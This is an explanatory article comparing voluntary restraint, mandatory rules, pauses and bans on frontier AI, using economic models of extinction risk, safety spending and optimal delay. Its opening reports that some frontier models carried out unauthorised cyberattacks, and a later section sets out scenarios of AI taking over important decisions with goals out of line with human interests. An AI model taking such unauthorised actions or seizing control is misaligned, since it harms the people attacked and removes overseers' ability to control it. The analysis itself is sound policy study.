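# Voluntary Restraint, Regulation, Pauses and Bans on Advanced AI: A Comparison of Their Costs and Benefits

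## Which four options are being compared, and against what?

A handful of companies develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are called frontier developers because they train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. By the end of 2026 their models could solve long, complex problems alone and wrote code for the companies that built them. Some had also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also expects great gains in medicine, science and reducing poverty, and Anthropic is still building frontier models.

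People who want to limit advanced AI development have four broad options. Voluntary restraint means that developers choose to hold back. Mandatory rules set legal conditions for continuing development. A pause stops development for a time, and a ban makes some kinds of system illegal.

### The four options

The four options differ in who sets the limit, whom it binds, what it covers (training a model, deploying it, or using it for some purpose), and how it ends.

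Voluntary restraint is a developer's own choice to delay, limit or safeguard its work, with no legal duty to do so. It can cover any stage of the work, binds nobody else, and ends when the company thinks fit. For example, Anthropic decided to postpone the pretraining of its next models (the long first stage of training) from November 2026 to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then with its own progress on security and alignment.

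Under mandatory rules, development continues, but developers have legal duties such as testing, audits and reporting. A legislature or agency sets the rules, which bind every developer in its territory that meets the law's criteria, including those that would never have volunteered. They last until someone repeals or amends them. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which may then do the same.

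A pause halts the training or deployment of models above a set level, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development while Congress writes laws. It modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

A ban has no planned end. It prohibits building or deploying a defined class of system, so its scope depends on the definition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. Legislators can repeal a ban, but it stays in force if they do nothing, whereas a fixed-term pause expires. A pause with conditions falls between the two, because it works as a ban if nobody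 ever meets the conditions.

A pause can also be either voluntary or required by law. OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). The Sanders and Casar bill would make a pause legally binding. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop for six months and governments to impose a pause if they refused. As with any voluntary restraint, a company can end a voluntary pause at will, while a mandatory pause needs inspectors and penalties, just as other mandatory rules do.

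"Moratorium" is easier to misread. In the American debate of 2025 it meant a freeze on state AI laws. Congress would have stopped the states from regulating AI while companies kept developing it, which is close to the opposite of a pause on development. The dispute continues as a debate over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. Congress had not settled it by December 2026. The reworked FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

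Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which may be one country or many. It is not a fifth option, because a company can pace itself and a law can impose a pace on everyone.

Few real proposals fit only one of the four options. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a bill that combines a ban, a pause and a new regulator. In a late November statement, OpenAI proposed shared standards, with a limit on superintelligence that could rise over time. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but one of his principles for legislation would let the government block the training or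 deployment of a model whose capabilities had outpaced its safeguards, which would amount to a pause for its developer.

| Proposal | Voluntary restraint | Mandatory rules | Pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill (ABC News) | – | New federal department with safety rules | Until the department and its rules are in place | Superintelligence |
| Amodei's November essay | Anthropic's own delay and first steps | Risk assessment, testing, audits | Government power to block a model when safeguards lag | – |
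| OpenAI's November statement | A commitment for every laboratory to keep humans in control | Shared standards, by law or agreement | No progress past a threshold without proof of safeguards | A cap on superintelligence, though one that can rise |
| Irreplaceable's campaign (WPXI) | – | To follow, once Congress has had time | All frontier development | – |

Because a bill can combine several options, it is risky to judge an option by the bill that contains it. Someone may reasonably support the regulator in the Sanders and Casar bill but oppose its ban.

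### Welfare, and why private choices can go wrong

Comparing the options requires a common measure of their effects on people. Economists use welfare, which is how well people's lives go, summed or weighed by a stated rule. Because the effects of AI policy are uncertain, they usually use expected welfare, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products.

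A small change in the estimated risk can reverse the ranking of two options, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose full speed has a 90% chance of raising welfare by 10 units and a 10% chance of lowering it by 50. Its expected gain is 9 − 5 = 4. A slower course has a 98% chance of raising welfare by 5 units and a 2% chance of lowering it by 50, so its expected gain is 4.9 − 1 = 3.9. If the chance of loss at full speed is 11% instead of 10%, its expected gain falls to 3.4, and the slower course has the higher expected gain. Nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI to within one percentage point, so there is reason to doubt any confident ranking based on such a calculation.

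The comparison also depends on how gains and losses are added up. A plain sum counts a gain to a shareholder the same as an equal gain to a hungry family, while other rules give more weight to people who have the least.

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who did not make it. A company that releases a model early collects the revenue, while a stranger may suffer a cyberattack that the model makes possible. Other externalities are benefits. If AI helps to find a drug that saves a patient's life, her survival may be worth far more to her family than the developer earns from the drug. So externalities alone do not show that companies develop AI too fast. That depends on whether the harms or the benefits are larger, and on whether they change with the speed of development.

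Competition makes the problem worse. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions under which individually sensible choices lead to a result that everyone regrets. There are several independent actors. Each has an option that harms the others, and taking it is better for that actor than holding back, whatever the others do. Everyone would still be better off if all held back than if none did, but an agreement to hold back is hard to enforce.

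If either of two developers races, it gains 3 units and the other loses 5. Each is better off racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up at −2. If both had held back, each would have ended up at 0.

Dasdan's paper is a preliminary, single-author working paper written with AI assistance, but its conditions come from long-established game theory. It is less certain that frontier AI meets all five. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which fits the model. Amodei argues that restraint also brings rewards, since recruits favour careful companies and rivals then copy them. If those rewards are large enough, racing is not always the better strategy. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses fail to materialise, but at least one short pause has happened since.

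The social planner is the imagined decision-maker in an economic model who chooses what is best for everyone. In the two-developer example, the planner would have both hold back. The difference between the planner's choice and the companies' choice measures the most that a limit could gain. A real law will usually gain less, because government officials lack information, face elections and answer mainly to their own citizens.

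### Time and catastrophe

Limits on AI mostly change when benefits and harms occur, so the value of these limits depends on how much later years count. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model lowers the weight of later benefits and harms. At 1% a year, a benefit 30 years away counts for about 74% as much as the same benefit today, and at 5% for about 23%.

The choice of discount rate matters most for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because the loss would continue forever. If welfare would otherwise stay at a steady level forever, extinction would be equivalent to losing about 100 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1%, but only about 20 years at 5%. Two analysts using these rates would therefore differ fivefold on how bad extinction would be, even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

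Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Amodei rejects comparisons that treat the chance of disaster as fixed. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and hold back their models. A comparison of policies has to assume he is at least partly right, because if no choice about how to build AI could change the odds, restraint and rules would be pointless and only never building the systems would help. The value of each option depends on how much it changes the probability of harm, which can't be determined from an estimate of the risk alone.

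### The baseline

An option's effect is the difference between what happens with it and the baseline, which is what would happen without it. The baseline is easy to get wrong. It is neither the world today nor a world without any limits.

In early December 2026, the US baseline already included a good deal of voluntary restraint. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia had signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump favoured "self-policing". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Several states had begun to pass their own AI laws.

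The November elections gave Democrats majorities, starting in January, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and in a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Sanders declared AI a national emergency, though only the president has the power to do so, and Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January for a pause and a ban. Other lawmakers preferred federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation or compulsory incident reports. Lawmakers had reached no consensus, and Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. A forecast of what happens without a given bill therefore has to include some chance that Congress passes a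 different one, and a larger chance that it passes nothing.

The baseline should also include what rivals do. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by three weeks and then waits for six. The world reaches the next level of capability three weeks later than it would have, and the rival gets there first. It would therefore be a mistake to count a full six weeks of safety benefit or of lost medical progress.

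The same issue arises on a larger scale between countries. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei argues instead that tighter export controls on chips would preserve the American lead and so give American companies room to be careful. China's pace during an American slowdown would depend partly on American policy, so an estimate that treats it as fixed will be misleading.

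An option as enforced can also differ from the same option as designed. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, for example, but Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad. This is leakage, the movement of restricted activity to firms or countries that the restriction does not reach. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule to address this loophole only on 16 November 2026. An analyst who had scored the controls on their text would have overstated their effect on AI training by Chinese developers. Scoring a company's promises or a ban with severe penalties on their wording risks the same mistake.

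### Four tests

The first test is how much benefit an option would delay or prevent. If a treatment arrives a year late, some patients will have died in the meantime, but later patients can still receive it. A ban may rule out a benefit altogether if no permitted system can supply it.

The second is the harm it avoids. A delay avoids little harm if the same danger returns unchanged when it ends, so its value depends heavily on whether anyone uses the time to reduce the danger. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* lists ways to do this, such as improving security around biological laboratories and improving alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend.

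The third criterion is enforceability, which means that someone must be able to detect and punish breaches. At present even detection is weak. OpenAI says it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. If only careful developers obey a limit, the least careful one may take the lead.

The fourth test concerns people who have no say in the decision. Company directors in San Francisco and legislators in Washington don't answer to a farmer in Kenya, a patient in India or anyone not yet born, though these people may all gain from AI or suffer from it. An expected-welfare sum can include them, but only after somebody has decided how much each of them counts.

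## How much risk of catastrophe would AI's benefits justify?

An option that prevents harm usually gives up some benefit too, so comparing options requires deciding how much extinction risk a given gain in prosperity would justify. Charles Jones (2023), a growth economist at Stanford University, tries to work this out in *The A.I. Dilemma* by asking how long a social planner should keep using an AI that makes everybody richer but might kill everybody.

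### The stopping rule

Suppose AI raises consumption (what a person buys and uses in a year) at a rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability d of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). The planner's only decision is T. Let u(c) be the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner then chooses T to maximise

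expected welfare = e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

For simplicity, the calculation treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, after which survivors' consumption stays constant forever. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

One more year of AI costs a chance d of losing u(c). It also brings extra consumption of g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to welfare (the marginal utility of consumption). The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when d × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Rearranged, this is

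u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/d.

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The right side, g/d, is the growth AI delivers per unit of extinction risk. So the planner should keep using AI until a year of life is worth g/d times a year's consumption. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and lose more by dying, so in most of the utility functions economists use, the left side rises as people get richer, until it reaches that limit.

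Jones starts from the value US agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk, g/d, is 10, and the planner should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption.

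How long that takes depends on the shape of u. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, so ln c has to reach 4. Consumption must therefore rise to about 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. For comparison, US income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The probability of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

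The planner stops sooner if the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster. Economists describe how fast it falls off with a risk-aversion parameter, γ, which is 1 for log utility. At γ = 2 the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. At γ = 3 the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%.

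If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never starts using AI, whichever of these values γ takes. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", yet with log utility the planner uses AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never uses it if the risk is 2%.

Under log utility, a lower yearly risk also leads the planner to use AI for so much longer that the total risk rises. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner would use AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. This odd result is a good reason not to treat log utility as the cautious, neutral choice.

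### Why the curvature matters so much

A higher γ means greater aversion to risk. Someone with log utility (γ = 1) is indifferent to an even bet between doubling their consumption and halving it. Someone with γ = 2 would reject that bet, and would risk losing at most a third of their consumption for an even chance of doubling it.

At γ = 2, utility also has a ceiling. On the scale used above, a person today gets 6 units of welfare a year, and infinite consumption would give them 7. Getting richer can't raise their welfare by more than a sixth, so it can't make up for a large chance of losing everything. Under log utility, which has no ceiling, a big enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk.

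A second version of the model adds ordinary growth and longer lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes infinite (a "singularity"). AI also brings a one-off chance that everyone dies. The table shows the highest chance Jones's planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
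|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption barely changes the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it about sixfold. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra goods do. In this model, the planner discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of it because people die. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. The planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction for that gain alone.

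This result depends on how the planner adds up welfare. With a fixed birth rate, the population grows when fewer people die, so part of the gain comes from having more people. A planner who counted only the average welfare of those alive at each date would see no gain from longer lives. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he notes, many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

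Giving more weight to the distant future doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because many future generations would live longer too.

Macroeconomists mostly use a γ of 1 or more. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, instead estimates γ from how the value people put on their lives rises with income, and gets only about 0.3 to 0.8. This is a problem for the model because its figure of 6 comes from the same kind of evidence. At γ = 0.5 and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner never stops using AI, even though extinction becomes practically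 certain, because the survivors' wealth would grow faster than their chance of surviving shrinks. Few people would call that a sensible policy. Studies of this kind look at small differences in income and in the risk of death, so they are probably a poor guide to a 55-fold rise in income or a threat to everyone at once. Still, the case for confidently choosing γ = 2 rests more on how reasonable its results seem than on measurement.

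### A much stricter answer

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something close to it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four questions. Does AI arrive that can do every economically valuable task better than people? Does it take over the important decisions? Are its goals out of line with human flourishing? If they start out in line, does it fail to correct them when circumstances change? With p₁ to p₄ as the probabilities of a yes to each,

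p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step had a 50% chance, p(doom) would be about 19%. The second term covers the possibility that an AI starts well and goes wrong later, which Jones's one-off risk leaves out.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways AI could go wrong. It may not care about people at all. It may pursue too narrow a version of human welfare and neglect something vital, such as fresh water. It may pursue too broad a version that includes something lethal, such as an irresistible drug. It may let the side effects of growth build up until they are deadly. Or it may stop working after people have come to depend on it.

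There are also three outcomes without a catastrophe: no such AI arrives, it arrives but doesn't take over, or it takes over and remains both well-meaning and correctable. Growiec and Prettner assume that only the last brings explosive growth, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. They compare growth of 5% to 40% a year after a takeover with 1.75% without one. This largely omits the possibility that people stay in charge and AI still speeds up growth considerably, which is what most supporters of rules or pacing hope for.

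In the main case, with γ = 2, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner accepts a takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. If extinction is certain at a known date, the planner accepts only if that date is at least 379 years away. If the risk keeps rising with consumption, the planner always refuses. With log utility, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 45%.

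One of the listed results looks like an error. According to the paper, the planner would accept a 30% immediate risk followed by a 30% chance of later extinction if the later extinction comes at least 1,785 years after the takeover. But a planner who refuses an immediate risk of 1 in 1,000 would also refuse one of 30%, whatever happened afterwards.

The 1 in 100,000 figure also deserves less weight than it might seem to. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a consumption of 1 unit, and their results imply that people start out at about 47,000 units. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's paper. If a unit is a dollar, a year of life is worth more than $2 billion. Using Jones's value of 6 with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates raises the acceptable risk to about 8%. So at γ = 2, the two papers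 disagree almost entirely because they set the zero point of utility differently, and very little because of the list of scenarios.

The paper also estimates how much people would pay for safety. With log utility, they would permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. At γ = 2, they would give up almost everything. The log figures are less extreme than they sound, because the economy would be growing by 30% a year. Someone who gave up 87.5% would be back at today's standard of living after about seven years, but if growth were 3%, it would take about 70 years.

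### How much to spend on safety

Two years after his first paper, Jones (2025) assumed in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that someone will develop advanced AI, and asked how much spending its risks would justify. He began with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. The comparison is only suggestive because, as he says, there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

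The value of a life gives a firmer starting point. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. This would be the right amount to pay if the spending were certain to eliminate the risk. Since it isn't, the model must also include an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk.

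In the baseline, AI carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When one assumption is changed at a time, the best annual spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if the calculation also includes a future generation as large as today's population.

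Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, and Jones drew this number from a range he chose. The results therefore show how the answer varies with his assumptions, not how likely it is that large spending is worthwhile.

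The case for a smaller sum is stronger. In August 2025 Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but it would need to have grown 2,000-fold to reach $100 billion. The case for spending more does not require much concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

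Governments actually spend much less on such risks. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked at American defences against asteroids, another threat to everyone at once. She assumed that about $3 billion of spending had halved the risk of devastation, which would save about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million implied by Jones's method. Her estimate is rough, and the fact that governments spend little doesn't prove that they should. But it is a reason not to assume that a government will spend as much as Jones's model implies it should. Chevalier also points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and that countries that pay nothing would benefit from the safety research of those that pay.

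Taking extinction seriously may also make people less willing to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that it makes people more impatient. Parents can usually hope that something of them will live on in their children, but extinction would kill the children too, so the full yearly extinction risk is added to the discount rate. A more impatient society invests less in the future, including in its own survival. In Jones's spending model, doubling the risk instead raises the best level of spending on prevention from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP, because the planner can remove part of the added risk. A continuing risk that nobody can reduce only lowers the value of the future.

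### From a planner to a policy

A permanent ban is the option closest to the choice in these models, since it amounts to setting T at zero. The models support a ban if the risk is above the acceptable level and nobody can reduce it. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower, and that his calculations apply once no further reduction is possible. A high estimate of today's risk is therefore not enough to justify a permanent ban.

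Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk at about 10% to 25%. At γ = 2, this range is well above the 4.9% that faster growth alone would justify, but below the 29% that Jones's planner would accept if AI also halved the death rate. If these estimates are roughly right, the case for a ban depends largely on how much AI would lower the death rate by improving medicine.

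The acceptable risk also depends on which medical advances a ban would still allow. In Jones's model, the longer lives and the extinction risk come from the same AI. But if a ban on superintelligence left narrower medical systems legal, and these halved the death rate with no risk of extinction, superintelligence would add only faster growth. The acceptable risk at γ = 2 would then fall from 29% to about 4%. A well-drafted ban on the most dangerous systems could therefore be justified at a level of risk too low to justify banning all advanced AI. Whether narrower systems could halve the death rate is a question for medical researchers and can't be settled with a growth model.

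These models also assume that a halt costs nothing to enforce and that every company and country stops. If some development continued despite a ban, the ban would give up some of the benefits and leave some of the risk in place. In that case, the acceptable-risk figures can't show whether the ban is worthwhile.

They are even less useful for judging a pause, because the risk per year of use is constant in Jones's first model, which leaves out anything people might learn during the delay.

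The value of a life at least puts an upper limit on what mandatory rules should cost. A rule that lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. Even very expensive testing and audits would be worthwhile if they lowered the risk that much, but the models don't show whether they would.

Voluntary restraint leaves the decision to people who may not share the public's attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders of AI companies are less risk-averse than average, given the gambles that made them successful. Jones's first example shows how much this could matter. With a yearly risk of 1%, an executive with log utility would want to use AI for 40 years, while a citizen with γ = 2 would want to stop after four and a half. They would disagree about when to stop even if they agreed on every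 fact about AI and the executive sincerely cared about safety.

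## When is it worth waiting before going further?

In Jones's growth model, a year of using AI is equally dangerous whenever it happens, so delay has no benefit. In practice, researchers might use a delay to make AI safer. But people would go without its benefits in the meantime, and some would die before receiving them. Whether to wait depends on how fast the risk falls and how fast these losses add up.

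### A break-even rule

Suppose that an advanced AI system would bring benefits worth V if its launch went well, but that launching it today has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. The expected value of launching now is (1 − p)V. A delay of D years would lower the probability of catastrophe by x, but the benefits would also arrive later. If delayed benefits lose value at a yearly rate r, waiting is better when

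(1 − p + x) × V × e^(−rD) > (1 − p) × V.

V cancels out, which leaves

x > (1 − p)(e^(rD) − 1).

Bigger benefits from AI increase what we would lose from a delay and from a catastrophe in the same proportion, so they don't strengthen the case for haste.

The rate r can include a discount rate, the share of people who die each year before the benefits reach them, and the yearly chance that another disaster happens first. The table uses an assumed value of 10% for p.

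| Yearly loss from delay (r) | Risk reduction needed for a 1-year delay | Risk reduction needed for a 5-year delay | Longest worthwhile delay if it removed the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (a common discount rate) | 2.7 percentage points | 14.6 points (more than the whole risk) | 3.5 years |
| 0.8% (roughly the world's yearly death rate) | 0.7 points | 3.7 points | 13 years |
| 0.1% (very little loss) | 0.09 points | 0.45 points | 105 years |

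These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the true values of p and x.

The rule also ignores the value of the life people lead during the wait, which makes waiting look worse than it is. If AI would make every later year of life twice as good, the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay at r = 3% falls from 2.7 points to 1.2. If AI would make life ten times as good, it falls only to 2.4, because an ordinary year matters less by comparison.

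Each extra year of waiting has to be justified separately. The first year of safety work may lower the risk by three percentage points and the fifth by only a tenth of a point, in which case a short delay is worthwhile but a long one isn't. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, similarly compares the risk of launching with the risks that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish decision-makers who care about their own survival should accept even more risk, so sharing safety techniques with them may not lower the total risk, because it could persuade them to launch sooner.

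### Waiting in order to learn

A delay can be useful even if the technology gets no safer, because people may find out which uses are harmful before they depend on them. In the economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), businesses in many sectors can replace an old technology with a more productive one that might be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, but a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back.

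An example with invented numbers shows why it can be best to wait. Suppose an AI tool has an 80% chance of bringing a sector 5 units of benefit a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of bringing no benefit and doing 100 units of permanent damage. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if research will show within a year whether the tool is harmful, waiting for the answer has an expected value of 0.8 × 45 = 36, because the sector gives up at most one year of benefit and avoids the damage.

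In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is best to adopt a new technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. The longer society goes without discovering a serious harm, the more confident it can be that further use is safe. Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A more capable system offers larger gains but could also do more damage before anyone discovers the problem.

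Private firms adopt too fast because they don't bear all of the damage. In the example, a firm that received all the benefits but paid for only a tenth of the damage would expect 38 units from adopting now and 36 from waiting. It would adopt immediately, even though this would make society worse off.

A tax of more than 2 units on using the tool in the first year would make this firm wait. A single tax for all sectors works less well when sectors differ in their private profits and public harms. As Acemoglu and Lensman point out, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax high enough to stop the platforms might also keep AI out of sectors where it would do little harm. Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing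 down AI*.

This is an argument for mandatory rules on how businesses use AI more than for a halt to training. Limits on particular sectors also do nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control during training, before any sector has adopted it.

In the example, society learns about the harms through research, whether or not anyone uses the tool. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the conclusion can reverse if people learn only from real use, because a delay then postpones both the benefits and the knowledge. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists some harms of this kind: the costs of misinformation, disruption to education, and the possible replacement of workers.

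If people can learn only by using the tool, waiting a year in the example lowers the expected value from 20 to 16, because it loses a year's benefit without reducing the risk. A trial in a tenth of the sector is worth 34.4 if the harm is visible at that scale. If people could limit the damage to 10 units by withdrawing the tool after a year, adopting it everywhere at once would be worth 38, slightly more than the trial. Gans likewise finds that the case for moving quickly is stronger when a decision can be reversed.

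The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gans has the better argument about harms that appear in ordinary use and that people can reverse, such as a bad effect on schools. His argument doesn't extend to extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from it. Many harms fall between these two. In an article for Business & Finance, Gans himself recalls leaded petrol, which caused lead poisoning, and Freon, which damaged the ozone layer. People learned about these harms from use, and governments eventually banned both products, but only after a great deal of damage. Gans accepts that a pause on AI may be advisable, but he wants the fears behind it to rest on more than speculation.

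### How long should people alive today want to wait?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers this to Russell's comparison with Russian roulette, which suggests that anyone who doesn't play is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom calculates when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count.

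He assumes they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises average life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means p must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

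The 97% figure is about average lifespans and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. By the same measure, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which few people would approve of.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of the waiting times he finds to be best, without discounting.

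| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

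Adding a 3% discount rate makes the waits longer. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, for example, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. In the break-even rule, r has the opposite effect. The results differ because Bostrom counts the ordinary life that people would lose in a catastrophe. Discounting greatly reduces the value of living for centuries but has less effect on the value of the next few decades, so people have more reason to protect what they already have. If AI would also make life much better, discounting can favour haste again, because impatient people want the better life soon.

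One of Bostrom's assumptions overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people 40 years of life on average, he has them die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year. But only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, at 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today will die much later, when they are old. If the rate in his formula is 0.8%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to almost 11 years. The true best wait is a little shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still much longer than eight months.

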